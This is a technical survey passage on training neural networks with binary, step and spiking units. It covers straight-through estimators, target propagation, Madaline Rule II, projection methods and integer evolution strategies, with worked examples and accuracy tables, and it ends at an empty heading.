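The distinction between weights and activations matters when reading claims about "one-bit" networks. *1 bit is all we need* (2025) refers to networks whose parameters are single bits. Restricting activations seems to reduce accuracy more than restricting weights. *SURGE* (2026) lists ImageNet results for ResNet-18, an image-recognition network that scores 69.6% at full precision. A 2016 method with one-bit weights and four-bit activations scored 59.2%, while two methods from the same year with one bit for both scored 42.2% and 51.2%. The three methods differ in other ways, so this is only a rough comparison.

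### Spiking units through time

A spiking unit has the same threshold, but it also has a memory. Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi (2025), in *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks*, describe it in discrete time steps. Leaving out connections within the layer, the unit's potential u and output o are:

uₜ = βuₜ₋₁ + (weighted input at time t) − θoₜ₋₁

oₜ = H(uₜ − θ)

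The factor β, between 0 and 1, makes the potential leak away, and subtracting the threshold θ resets the unit after a spike. With β = 0.9, θ = 1 and an input of 0.4 at every step, the potential rises from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, and the unit spikes. The reset brings the potential to 0.38 at the next step, and the unit spikes again two steps after that.

To train such a network, backpropagation treats each time step as a further layer and works backwards through all of them:

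∂E/∂uₜ = s(uₜ − θ) · ∂E/∂oₜ + β · ∂E/∂uₜ₊₁

Here ∂E/∂oₜ includes the effect of a spike on other units and on the unit's own reset. Only the first term contains the substitute derivative. The second term carries the gradient through the potential's leak, which is an ordinary multiplication with a true derivative. In the example, a small increase in the first input raises the potential at the third step by 0.81 times as much, and the backward pass computes that factor exactly. A spiking unit therefore carries some correct gradient through time even though its output is a step function. The computer must store the unit's state at every time step for the backward pass.

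Some spiking networks use binary units only after training. *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks* (2026) describes SpikeYOLO, an object detector whose units output whole numbers from 0 to D during training. The finished network converts each number into D binary time steps. Training therefore avoids the hardest case, in which units have only two outputs.

Networks trained on recordings divided into one number of frames may also lose accuracy when that number changes. In the same paper, a spiking transformer trained on gesture recordings divided into 16 frames scored about 89%, but its accuracy fell to between 21.9% and 82.6% when the recordings were divided into other numbers of frames, from 2 to 64.

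### When the false gradient points downhill

The loss on a finite dataset changes in steps, so it has no useful true gradient to compare with the substitute. The average loss over infinitely many inputs is smooth, because a small shift in a unit's boundary changes its output for only a small share of inputs. Yin and colleagues used this average to analyse the method theoretically.

Their network has one hidden layer of step units, all using the same weight vector w on different patches of the input, and trainable output weights v. The inputs are normally distributed, and a network of the same form with weights w\* and v\* supplies the labels. One of the substitutes they studied is the slope of a ReLU, which is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. If θ is now the angle between w and w\*, the inner product of the average false gradient for w and the true gradient is

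sin θ · (v · v\*)² / (2(2π)^1.5 · ‖w‖)

This is never negative, so the false gradient never points against the true one. Yin and colleagues also bounded the false gradient's size. With a small enough learning rate, the average loss therefore falls at every update until training reaches a minimum, possibly only a local one, or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. Using the slope of a clipped ReLU as the substitute derivative gives the same guarantee.

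The identity version does not, although its inner product is twice as large. The network can have a bad local minimum where w points opposite to w\*. The identity version's average gradient is not zero there, so it moves the weights away and the loss rises. This is hardly a defect in this small network, because there is no reason to stay at a bad minimum and the false gradient does vanish at the correct solution.

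The experiments are stronger evidence against the identity version. Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with full-precision weights and activations rounded to a few levels, and measured accuracy with each substitute:

| Activations | Identity | ReLU slope | Clipped ReLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 46.5% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| 4 bits | 54.2% | 86.6% | 91.2% |

After training with the clipped version had reached a good solution, switching to the identity version made the training loss rise within 20 passes through the data, even at a tiny learning rate. All three substitutes gave over 98% accuracy on LeNet-5, a much shallower network for handwritten digits, so a poor substitute mainly harms deep networks.

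The choice of substitute matters less among those that fade on both sides of the threshold. In *SAGE*, Nair and Rizk (2026) adjusted the steepness of the slope during training and improved the accuracy of spiking transformers on CIFAR by up to one or two points. *A2SG* (2026), which uses an adaptive, lopsided slope, reports 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a spiking VGG-16 network, compared with 93.3% to 94.4% for earlier methods.

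### Random units

Shekhovtsov and Yanush put the method on a firmer footing by making the units random. Each unit subtracts noise z from its total before taking the sign, so it outputs +1 with probability F(a), where F is the cumulative distribution of the noise. The average loss then changes smoothly with a. With the other units held fixed, its derivative is exactly

F′(a) · [L(+1) − L(−1)]

where L(+1) and L(−1) are the losses with this unit set to each of its two outputs. Calculating that difference for every unit would take far too many evaluations of the network. The straight-through estimator replaces it with a straight-line extrapolation from the output that occurred, 2 · ∂L/∂x, where x is the unit's output. The substitute slope is therefore 2F′(a).

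Each common substitute derivative corresponds to a kind of noise. Uniform noise between −1 and 1 gives the clipped version, and logistic noise gives the slope of a tanh curve. Walker and colleagues show that substitute gradients in step networks without noise have the same form, so they can be read as estimates of the true gradients of the same networks with noise.

The extrapolation is still wrong whenever the loss is curved between the unit's two outputs. Suppose L = x². Since x is always +1 or −1, the loss is always 1 and the true derivative is zero. With uniform noise and a = 0.5, however, the average estimate is 1, so gradient descent pushes a towards zero without reducing the loss.

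The misleading example above has the same cause, and there the error is easy to remove. A hidden output h of 0 or 1 is equal to its own square, so replacing h² with h leaves the loss unchanged at both values:

E = ½w₂²h − w₂dh + ½d²

The derivative with respect to h is now 0.32 − 0.24 = 0.08. This is exactly the difference between the two losses, and it keeps the unit off. Shekhovtsov and Yanush give this correction for any layer of binary units that feeds a linear output with squared loss, but deeper layers have no such simple fix.

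A wider layer makes the substitute derivative more accurate because each unit has less effect on the loss, and a straight line approximates a small change better. At the start of training, the error from this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n units. Most practical networks use deterministic threshold units rather than random ones, which adds another error. That error becomes small only once the noisy version of each unit would almost always give the same output.

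The straight-through estimator's bias grows with depth. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) derives the estimator from a more accurate method by replacing each layer's probability curve with its tangent, and finds that the resulting errors compound from layer to layer. The bias is small when each unit's total input, relative to its noise, varies little and stays near zero, where the probability curve is almost straight. The curve is also steepest there, which keeps gradients from vanishing.

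Unbiased estimators exist, but they need more computation. According to Walker and colleagues, the method introduced in *ARM* (2018) needs two forward passes per layer. In a test where networks with two layers of 200 random binary units predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, ARM fitted new digits better than straight-through training, so the bias measurably worsened the fit. As a compromise, Hooper and Shekhovtsov (2026) define a general family of estimators in *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators* and find those with the least random variation for a limited amount of bias.

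Some hardware produces the noise naturally. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (Dou, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) models units whose output is the presence or absence of one electron or photon. The electron unit's firing probability follows a logistic curve. In simulations, networks with one hidden layer exceeded 97% accuracy on MNIST, even when the backward pass used a few measured outputs instead of the true probabilities.

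### Guarantees from finite data

Yin's result assumes unlimited data. Jeong and colleagues analysed finite samples for a network with one-bit activations and n one-bit first-layer weights. The output weights are fixed and known, the inputs are normally distributed, and a network of the same form generates the labels, possibly with noise. They proved that, with N examples, the false gradient is close to

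c(w − w\*) + an error of order √(n/N)

where w\* is the correct binary weight vector and c is a positive constant. The weights are scaled to ±1/√n, so each wrong weight receives a push of about that size towards its correct sign. The push outweighs the error once N is larger than about n².

Each hidden real-valued weight then stays on the correct side of zero except for brief periods, so averaging the binary weights over many updates and taking the signs recovers w\* exactly. The proof requires about n⁴ examples for all the current weights to be correct at once. Ignoring constants, 100 weights would require 10,000 examples with averaging and 100 million without it.

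With noisy labels, the network can repeatedly reach the correct weights, leave them and return. Jeong and colleagues regard this movement as useful because it also keeps training from stalling at wrong weights. Their guarantee depends on the input distribution. In experiments with other distributions, training failed to converge, and normalising the data improved the results.

These theorems concern finding the right weights. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, studies how well the trained network predicts new data, without assuming that the inputs are normally distributed or that a true network generated the labels. The analysis covers the identity version of the estimator with fixed output weights of equal size, first-layer weights that start at zero, and hinge loss, which is zero once an answer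 is correct by a set margin.

With m hidden units and output signs aⱼ, every weight vector then stays a multiple of one shared vector u:

wⱼ = aⱼu/√m

If the layer is wide enough, u follows the perceptron rule exactly. Suppose a linear boundary separates the classes with margin γ and no input is longer than R. After one pass through n examples, a set of weights chosen at random from the run has an expected error of at most R²/(γ²n). With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 1%. Without a margin, the gap between a related loss and its best achievable value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if training makes about n² updates.

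This is the strongest guarantee so far for new data, but the network it covers always predicts sign(u · x), which is linear. The hidden layer therefore adds nothing, and the network could not learn XOR with any number of hidden units. The proof does not cover real networks, because they start from random weights and their units do not all share one direction.

### Accuracy against full precision

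The clearest comparison uses a single architecture. *SURGE* collects these results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet:

| Method | Bits (weights/activations) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 32/32 | 69.6% |
| BNN (2016) | 1/1 | 42.2% |
| XNOR-Net (2016) | 1/1 | 51.2% |
| Bi-Real Net (2018) | 1/1 | 56.4% |
| ReCU (2021) | 1/1 | 61.0% |
| SURGE, one-stage training | 1/1 | 62.0% |
| SURGE, two-stage training | 1/1 | 66.7% |

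Two-stage training typically binarises the activations first and the weights afterwards. The gap to full precision has shrunk from 27 points to about three. The binary network needs about an eleventh as many operations as the full-precision one, a much smaller reduction than the theoretical 58-fold speed-up from binary arithmetic.

Larger binary networks are more accurate. *Join the High Accuracy Club on ImageNet with A Binary Neural Network* (Guo, Bethge and colleagues, 2022) introduced BNext, the first binary network to pass 80% accuracy on ImageNet, at 80.57%. BNext keeps its first and last layers at eight bits and learns partly from the outputs of full-precision networks, a technique called distillation. It is also much larger than ResNet-18, so its score does not show that binarisation preserves accuracy.

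Transformers lose more when binarised. *SURGE* reports that binarising the language model BERT lowers its average score on GLUE, a set of language tests, from 83.9 to 72.0. Its score on the test of whether sentences are grammatical falls from 59.7 to 24.1. Gupta, Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond a Single Sign*, trained a binary vision transformer on ImageNet for 100 passes and reached about 60% accuracy.

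Spiking transformers do better on images. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) reports ImageNet accuracies of 74.81% for Spikformer, 77.07% for the Spike-driven Transformer, 77.64% for Spikingformer and over 80% for newer hierarchical designs. Full-precision vision transformers of similar size typically score in the low 80s. These spiking networks generally keep full-precision weights, so only their activations are one-bit. Spikformer also runs for four time steps, so each unit has five possible spike counts, from zero to four, instead of two outputs.

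### The parts that carry the result

The table roughly shows how the designs developed. XNOR-Net added real-valued scaling factors, which restore some of the size information that binarisation removes, and scored nine points higher than BNN. Bi-Real Net added more real-valued shortcuts and gained another five points. Each method also changed other things, so these gains don't isolate the effect of any one component.

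Other evidence also suggests that shortcuts matter. In an untrained stack of plain sign layers, the similarity between inputs fades within a few layers, but a real-valued shortcut preserves it through many more. Guo and colleagues plotted the loss around trained networks and found that a directly binarised ResNet-18 had a jagged, broken loss surface, which shortcuts made more orderly. In *BD-Net*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that placing the shortcut before normalisation stabilised training. Combined with some three-valued operations, this let them binarise a compact type of layer that earlier attempts had failed to binarise.

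Batch normalisation keeps the totals near the threshold. *PiC-BNN* (2026) calls it essential because it makes units use both +1 and −1. A unit that gives the same output for every example carries no information, and if its totals are all far from zero, the clipped derivative is zero and the gradient cannot correct the unit. According to the theory of Walker and colleagues, totals near zero also reduce the bias of the false gradient.

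Other methods can replace batch normalisation. Walker and colleagues trained deep residual networks without normalisation layers by learning a suitable amount of noise. *Batch Normalization-Free Fully Integer Quantized Neural Networks via Progressive Tandem Learning* (2025) reports 90.8% on CIFAR-10 for a one-bit network without batch normalisation, compared with 90.2% for DoReFa-Net, an established method.

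Better gradients have brought smaller gains. *SURGE* adds a full-precision branch beside each binary layer and then subtracts the branch's output, so the forward pass does not change. The backward pass ignores the subtraction, so the branch supplies an extra gradient, including for totals that clipping would cut off. On CIFAR-10 this raised a binary ResNet-20's accuracy from 87.4% to 88.0%, while the full-precision network scored 92.1%. The result suggests that a good part of the remaining gap comes from information lost in the forward pass, although the correction may leave much of the bias in place.

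Gupta and colleagues tried to recover some of that information by comparing each total with two thresholds and passing on both outputs separately. This raised a binary vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.6% to 75.8%. Averaging the two outputs into one number gave 75.3%. On ImageNet, the best two-threshold version was 0.06 points ahead in single runs, which is too little to count as an improvement.

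## Choosing targets for hidden step units

If the training examples specified what each hidden step unit should output, each unit would be a perceptron, and the perceptron rule or linear programming could find its weights. Several methods therefore choose a desired output, called a target, for each hidden unit on each example, and train the units separately. The hard part is then choosing the targets rather than computing derivatives. The only method of this kind to have trained step units on ImageNet chooses its targets with a rule equivalent to a substitute derivative.

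### Feasible targets

Friesen and Domingos call a set of targets feasible if every unit can produce its own targets when it receives the targets of the layer below as inputs. For XOR with two hidden units, the four examples need eight hidden targets, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose them. Only 16 are feasible. One of these consists of the outputs of the earlier pair of units, which compute "at least one input is on" and "both are on". A choice is infeasible if it requires the first unit to compute XOR by itself. It is also infeasible if it gives all four examples the same hidden targets, because the output unit would then give all four the same output.

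If the targets are feasible, training each unit separately produces a network that classifies every example correctly. Finding each unit's weights is then easy, so the NP-hardness of training a step network comes entirely from choosing the targets. Trying every choice is impractical even for small problems, since 100 examples and ten hidden units give 1,000 targets and about 10³⁰¹ ways to set them. Hill climbing takes less computation. It tries changing each target in turn, retrains the affected units and keeps the best change. It stops when no single change helps, which can leave it at a local minimum.

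### Madaline Rule II

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University used a related search decades earlier. They called a step unit with trainable weights an Adaline, for "adaptive linear neuron", and a network of them a Madaline. In 1962, William Ridgway trained a layer of Adalines that fed a fixed element, such as a majority vote. In *Madaline Rule II* (1988), Winter and Widrow extended the method to networks whose output units also learn.

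The rule leaves the weights alone when the network answers correctly. After a mistake, it finds the hidden unit whose total is closest to zero and changes that unit's weights just enough to flip its output. It keeps the change if the network now makes fewer output errors. Otherwise, it restores the weights and tries the unit whose total is next closest to zero.

In this example, a network has three sign units, two hidden and one output. The output unit computes AND, with a bias of −1 and two weights of 1. The input is (+1, −1), the desired output is +1, and the hidden units' totals are 0.2 and −0.6.

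| Trial | Hidden outputs | Output total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +1, −1 | −1 | wrong |
| Flip unit 1 | −1, −1 | −3 | still wrong, so undo |
| Flip unit 2 | +1, +1 | 1 | correct, so keep |

Suppose the second unit's bias and weights are (−0.1, −0.2, 0.3). Adding 0.3 times the input (1, −1), with a constant 1 in front for the bias, changes them to (0.2, 0.1, 0) and raises the unit's total from −0.6 to 0.3. The change also raises the total for another input, (−1, −1), from −0.2 to 0.1, so the unit's output flips there too. Starting with the least certain unit keeps the weight changes small and makes such side effects less likely. Winter and Widrow call this the minimal disturbance principle.

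If no single flip reduces the errors, the rule tries flipping pairs of units, then triples. A layer of 500 units has 124,750 pairs, so the search considers only units with small totals. If errors remain, the rule trains the output units instead. Training can also cycle, with the same hidden units switching back and forth to suit different examples. To counter this, Winter and Widrow presented the examples in random order and made units that had already changed often less likely to be chosen. Sometimes training stalled completely, and only a large change to the hidden layer could restart it, even though such a change violates the minimal disturbance principle.

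Winter and Widrow tested the rule on networks with 16 binary inputs. A fixed network with random weights supplied the correct answers. The training sets contained 650 or 1,500 of the 65,536 possible inputs. The trained networks rarely got every training example right, but their accuracy on new inputs stayed close to their training accuracy. Winter and Widrow wrote that many applications would need more than 90% accuracy, and they expected to reach that consistently with further refinement.

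### Targets from learned inverses

Target propagation avoids the search by calculating targets backwards from the output. Bengio (2014), in *How Auto-Encoders Could Provide Credit Assignment in Deep Networks via Target Propagation*, proposed learning an approximate inverse for each layer, partly in the hope of training discrete hidden units. Let hᵢ be the output of layer i, tᵢ its target, and gᵢ a learned function that estimates the layer's input from its output. The target for the layer below is then:

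tᵢ₋₁ = gᵢ(tᵢ)

The inverses learn by reconstructing each layer's input, with noise added so that they also work for values near those seen in training. Each layer then changes its weights to reduce the squared distance between its output and its target. This step requires a derivative within the layer but no chain rule across layers, and the backward path does not need the forward weights.

An imperfect inverse can give lower layers the wrong targets even when the network's output is already correct. Suppose a layer doubles its input, and the learned inverse is g(h) = 0.4h + 0.1 instead of h/2. An input of 1 then gives an output of 2. If the target for the output is also 2, nothing should change, but g(2) is 0.9, so the layer below gets a target of 0.9 instead of 1. In a deep network, these errors can build up from layer to layer.

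Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Difference Target Propagation*, corrected this by using only the difference between two outputs of the inverse:

tᵢ₋₁ = hᵢ₋₁ + gᵢ(tᵢ) − gᵢ(hᵢ)

In the example, the two inverse terms now cancel and the target stays at 1. If the output's target is 2.5, the new target below is 1 + 1.1 − 0.9 = 1.2, which the layer doubles to 2.4, removing four-fifths of the error. Lee and colleagues proved that, for smooth layers, reaching the lower target brings the upper layer closer to its own target if the inverse is accurate enough and the required change is small. According to *Multiplicative learning from observation-prediction ratios* (2025), there is still no general proof that training converges.

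On MNIST, a network with seven hidden layers of tanh units had a test error of 1.94% with difference target propagation and 1.86% with backpropagation. With ReLU units the gap was wider, at 3.15% against 1.62%. On CIFAR-10, tanh networks reached 50.7% accuracy with difference target propagation and 53.7% with backpropagation.

### One-bit signals between layers

Lee and colleagues also tested a network in which each unit in the first hidden layer calculated a tanh value and sent the second layer 1 if it was positive and 0 otherwise. The learned inverse received only the signs of the second layer's values, so a target in the second layer affected the first layer only if its sign differed from that of the current value.

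They compared three ways of training this network on MNIST. The straight-through estimator never brought the training error to zero, but its test results were fairly good. Leaving the first layer at its random weights and training the rest brought the training error to zero but gave poor test results. Difference target propagation learned more slowly, but its training error approached zero and its test results were good.

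This is direct evidence that targets can carry a useful signal across a hard threshold. However, the first layer was easier to train than a layer of true step units. Training compared each unit's smooth tanh value with the target, so the layer's own derivative was not zero. If a unit has only a binary output, the squared distance to the target is flat almost everywhere, and the layer would need something like the perceptron rule instead.

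Another test used two hidden layers of 200 random binary units, with targets for each unit's firing probability. The test error on MNIST was 1.54%, compared with 1.71% for the straight-through estimator. Firing probabilities are also smooth, so this result does not cover deterministic step units either.

### A target rule that becomes a substitute derivative

Friesen and Domingos keep the hidden units as deterministic steps and choose binary targets for them. Their full algorithm, feasible target propagation, works down from the output. It sets targets for one layer, trains the layers below to produce them, and revises the targets if those layers cannot. This is too slow for large networks, and matching every target would probably overfit. In their experiments, they used a simpler version that skips the feasibility checks and makes one small update per batch.

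The simpler version needs a quick way to choose targets. Let D be the derivative of the next layer's loss with respect to a hidden unit's output. This derivative exists because it does not pass through the unit's own step. The target is +1 if D is negative and −1 if D is positive:

t = −sign(D)

If the next layer's loss is convex and the target matches the unit's current output, flipping that unit alone cannot lower the loss. If the target differs from the output, flipping the unit may or may not lower the loss. In the example where the straight-through estimator fails, this rule would also set the target to "on", although turning the unit on raises the loss. A search that tests the flip first, as Madaline Rule II does, would reject it.

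Each unit also needs a loss that measures how well its total, a, agrees with its target. Friesen and Domingos first tried the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ta), but training stalled and became erratic, which they blamed partly on examples that the unit could never get right. They therefore capped the loss at 2, so that it is flat when a is outside the range from −1 to 1, and multiplied it by the size of D to give priority to the units with most effect on the next layer. Inside that range, the derivative with respect to a is:

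−t · |D| = sign(D) · |D| = D

Outside this range, the derivative is zero. This rule is exactly the clipped straight-through estimator. Replacing the capped hinge with a smoother loss, 1 + tanh(−ta), gives D(1 − tanh² a), so the substitute derivative becomes the slope of tanh. Friesen and Domingos see the equivalence as justifying the straight-through estimator, but it also means their practical method shares the estimator's weakness.

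They compared the smooth loss with the clipped straight-through estimator, using full-precision weights. The table also includes staircase activations with a few output levels.

| Network and data | Sign units: straight-through | Sign units: smooth loss | Staircase: straight-through | Staircase: smooth loss | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer, CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 81.3% | 85.6% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
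| 8-layer, CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 84.9% | 88.4% | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 46.7% | 47.3% | 59.4% | 60.7% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 49.1% | 47.8% | 60.6% | 64.3% | 69.1% |

With sign units, the smooth loss raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on three networks and lowered it by 1.3 points on ResNet-18, where the settings came from earlier work with the straight-through estimator. The gains were larger for staircases. Treating a staircase as a sum of steps, each with its own loss, suggests a different slope from the usual one, and using that slope raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 3.7 points in a single run.

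### Finding targets and weights together

In *A Projection-Based Framework for Gradient-Free and Parallel Learning*, Bergmeister, Lal and colleagues (2026) treat the weights and hidden values as unknowns that must satisfy many small constraints, rather than calculating the targets first. Each unit's output must equal its activation function applied to its input, each weight must have the same value everywhere it is used, and the final outputs must fit the labels. Training repeatedly projects the current values onto these constraints, replacing them with the nearest values that satisfy each one.

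A projection needs no derivative. Suppose a unit's total is −0.3, while the layer above requires an output of about 0.9. A step unit can satisfy its constraint by staying off, which moves the output from 0.9 to 0, or by turning on, which raises the total by just over 0.3 and the output by 0.1. Turning on is the smaller combined change, at about 0.32 against 0.9, so the projection selects it. The next projections adjust the weights to produce the higher total. Projections onto constraints that share no values can run in parallel, so the layers do not have to wait for one another.

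Bergmeister and colleagues' software, PJAX, includes a projection for rounded values, but their main experiments used ReLU units. They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on tasks that included MNIST, CIFAR-10 and predicting the next character in Shakespeare. Networks trained with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, were consistently the most accurate. Networks with four hidden layers trained poorly without shortcuts to the output, because each projection moves information only between neighbouring values. The main limit was memory, because the method stores a separate copy of a weight for every example and every image position that uses it. On a graphics processor with 96 gigabytes of memory, a four-layer convolutional network could have only 16 hidden units per layer. The projections are certain to converge only when the constraints are convex, and a neural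 network's constraints generally are not.

### Random targets

Targets can also help without coming from the output error at all. O’Shea and Rajendran, in *Closed-form feedback-free learning with forward projection* (2026), give each layer targets that mix its input with the correct label. If a is the layer's input, y the label, and Q and U fixed random matrices, the targets are:

sign(aQ) + sign(yU)

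Linear regression then finds the layer's weights in one calculation, as it does for the output layer of an extreme learning machine. The method trains the layers in order, passes through the data once, and does not differentiate the activation function.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it reached 86.3% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for random hidden layers and 88.4% for backpropagation. Training took 0.34 seconds instead of 22. On CIFAR-10 the three scores were 48.8%, 40.6% and 54.8%. Crude targets therefore work clearly better than leaving the hidden weights untrained, at least in these ReLU networks. Difference target propagation scored only 15.3% on CIFAR-10 in the same comparison. Lee and colleagues got a far higher score with a different network, so its accuracy seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

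### The largest tasks

Learned inverses have been hard to scale. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) found that several versions of target propagation did significantly worse than backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Towards Scaling Difference Target Propagation by Learning Backprop Targets* (2022) closed much of the gap by training the inverses so that the resulting weight updates matched those of backpropagation. The network performed better when the match was closer. The largest test used a convolutional network on ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes the method as almost on par with backpropagation on that test. Matching backpropagation's updates does not work for step networks, because those updates are zero below the last step layer.

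Recent work on training speed has the same limitation. *Trust Your Targets* (Castiglione, Buckley and Simpson, 2026) fits each layer's targets much more thoroughly than a single gradient step does. On MNIST, the method matched Adam's final error of 1.9% and reached 5% error with computation equivalent to about 740 backward passes instead of 7,300. The method sets the targets using derivatives of the layers above, and the experiments covered only small tanh networks.

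The largest task tried with step units is still full-size ImageNet, for which Friesen and Domingos used derivative-based targets. The evidence for learned inverses with binary signals comes from networks with two hidden layers trained on MNIST.

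## An integer language model trained by random perturbation

Evolution strategies add random noise to the weights, measure the loss, and move the weights towards the noise that lowered it, so they need neither hidden targets nor derivatives. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used this method to train a small language model that computes only with integers. It predicted text slightly better than a Transformer (the standard design for language models) of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation. But the Transformer was a weak baseline, and training the integer model took about 180 times as many hours on graphics processors (GPUs). The method needs so much computation because every perturbation changes all the weights at once, and a single loss value is not enough to tell which changes helped. Fine-tuning a model that has already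 learned from a large body of text takes far fewer perturbations.

### The average loss under random noise

Evolution strategies lower the average loss in a cloud of random points around the current weights, instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Let w be the list of weights, L(w) the loss, σ the size of the noise and z a list of independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average is:

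J(w) = E[L(w + σz)]

To find its slope, write the average as an integral of L(x) · p(x − w) over all points x, where p is the bell-shaped density of the noise. The weights w appear only in p, which is smooth even if L is not. Differentiating p multiplies it by (x − w)/σ², which is z/σ, and so:

∇J(w) = (1/σ) · E[z · L(w + σz)]

The right-hand side contains loss values but no derivative of the loss. In practice, an algorithm estimates it from N random directions, often testing each direction both ways:

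ĝ = (1/N) · Σ zᵢ · [L(w + σzᵢ) − L(w − σzᵢ)] / 2σ

Subtracting the two losses removes whatever they have in common, such as the difficulty of the current batch of examples.

In the earlier network with one hidden step unit, w₁ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.5, and the loss is 0.5 with the unit off and 0.02 with it on. Suppose we add noise 0.3z to w₁, where z is a standard normal variable. The unit then fires when z is above 1, which has a probability of 0.159, so the average loss is 0.424. The firing probability rises smoothly with w₁, and its slope at w₁ = 0.2 is about 0.81. The slope of the average loss is therefore −0.48 × 0.81 ≈ −0.39, so gradient descent correctly raises w₁.

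Individual estimates are much rougher. If z is 0.5, the two weights tested are 0.35 and 0.05, the unit is off both times, and the estimate is zero. If z is 1.5, the weights are 0.65 and −0.25, and the estimate is 1.5 × (0.02 − 0.5)/0.6 = −1.2. About 68% of pairs give zero, and the rest give values large enough to bring the average to −0.39. With noise of size 0.03 instead of 0.3, the unit would fire only about once in 10²³ tries.

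Evolution strategies also update w₁ correctly in the example where the straight-through estimator fails, because they compare losses that the network can produce. Turning the unit on raises the loss from 0.045 to 0.125, so the slope of the average loss is 0.08 × 0.81 ≈ +0.06. This positive slope lowers w₁, and the unit stays off.

Averaging the loss over nearby weights favours settings whose neighbours also do well, so the weights with the lowest average loss may not have the lowest loss themselves. This difference disappears as the noise shrinks. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, where the loss is smooth near the current weights, the update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights, d, grows, provided the noise size σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. In a pure step network the ordinary gradient is zero, so noise that small would be useless for training.

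### Cheap perturbations for large matrices

A graphics processor is fast when it can load a weight matrix once and apply it to hundreds of inputs. If every input has its own perturbed copy of the matrix, the processor must load a new matrix each time and uses each number in it only once. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that this gives less than one arithmetic operation per byte of memory traffic, while an Nvidia H100 needs about 300 to work at full speed.

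Their method, EGGROLL, builds each perturbation of an m × n matrix from two thin random matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with r columns:

E = ABᵀ/√r

The number r is the rank of the perturbation, and it is usually 1. A 256 × 256 matrix then needs 512 random numbers for each perturbation instead of 65,536. If M is the unperturbed matrix and u the input, the layer computes:

(M + σE)u = Mu + (σ/√r) · A(Bᵀu)

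The first term uses the same matrix M for every perturbation, so the processor can handle the whole population as one ordinary batch. The second term takes little computation because, at rank one, Bᵀu is a single number that scales the column A. In a speed test on a layer 8,192 units wide, EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary inference, and over a hundred times faster than with full random matrices.

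The processors do not need to store or send the noise. A random number generator always produces the same numbers from the same seed, so each processor can rebuild every perturbation and needs only the other processors' scores. If sᵢ is the score of perturbation Eᵢ, higher for a lower loss, the update is:

M ← M + (α/N) · Σ sᵢEᵢ

where α is the learning rate and N is now the number of perturbations. A single rank-one perturbation is very restricted, because it changes all the rows of the matrix in proportion to one another. The sum is free of this restriction. Its rank is the smallest of Nr, m and n, so 256 rank-one perturbations are enough for a full-rank update to a 256 × 256 matrix.

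### Training with integers only

The integer model, called EGG, is a recurrent network that reads text one character at a time. It has six layers of 256 units and about 4.9 million weights. The weights are integers from −127 to 127, and the activations are also integers. The network's nonlinearity comes from integer arithmetic, which clips results outside the permitted range, and it has no separate activation functions.

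The updates also use whole numbers. For each pair of opposite perturbations, the algorithm records only which one led to better predictions of the text, as +1, −1 or 0 for a tie. It adds up the perturbations multiplied by these values, then moves each weight whose total is large enough up or down by one level. In the recommended setting, the noise on each weight also has a standard deviation of about one level, compared with 16 for the initial weights. The threshold for moving a weight rises during training, so after 1,000 updates only about 6% of the weights change at each update.

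Sarkar and colleagues trained EGG on MiniPile, a collection of varied text, with populations of 2 to 1,048,576 perturbations. Each update used 16 sequences of text. They measured test loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text using the model's predictions. Uniform guessing scores 8. The best EGG model scored 3.40, and a Transformer with six layers of 256 units, trained by backpropagation on the same amount of text per update, scored 3.58. These scores mean that EGG gave the correct next byte a probability of about 9.5% on average (geometric mean), and the Transformer about 8.4%.

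The Transformer used 32-bit numbers and plain stochastic gradient descent. Transformers usually learn much better with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, so the comparison does not show that EGGROLL beats backpropagation as engineers normally use it. The architectures also differ, and a recurrent network may suit this small task better. The most important difference is computing time. Both methods had the same amount of data, but EGGROLL used 180 times as many GPU-hours. With that much computation, backpropagation could have trained a larger Transformer or made many more passes through the text. Sarkar and colleagues present the result more modestly, as a way to use extra computation when data are limited.

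Both scores are also poor for a language model. CodeSOTA's *parameter golf*, a third-party record of an OpenAI contest, lists a baseline of 1.22 bits per byte for models that fit in 16 megabytes and train in ten minutes or less. The comparison is rough because the contest uses different text and EGG's weights are only about 5 megabytes, but small models can clearly do far better than 3.4 bits per byte.

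EGG is good evidence that random perturbation can train a network whose true derivatives are useless because rounding makes them zero almost everywhere. It is weaker evidence about step units, because its 8-bit numbers have 255 levels instead of two, and signals travel much further through random networks with that many levels. The evidence is also weaker because EGG has shortcuts around its layers and normalises their inputs.

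### How many perturbations a gradient takes

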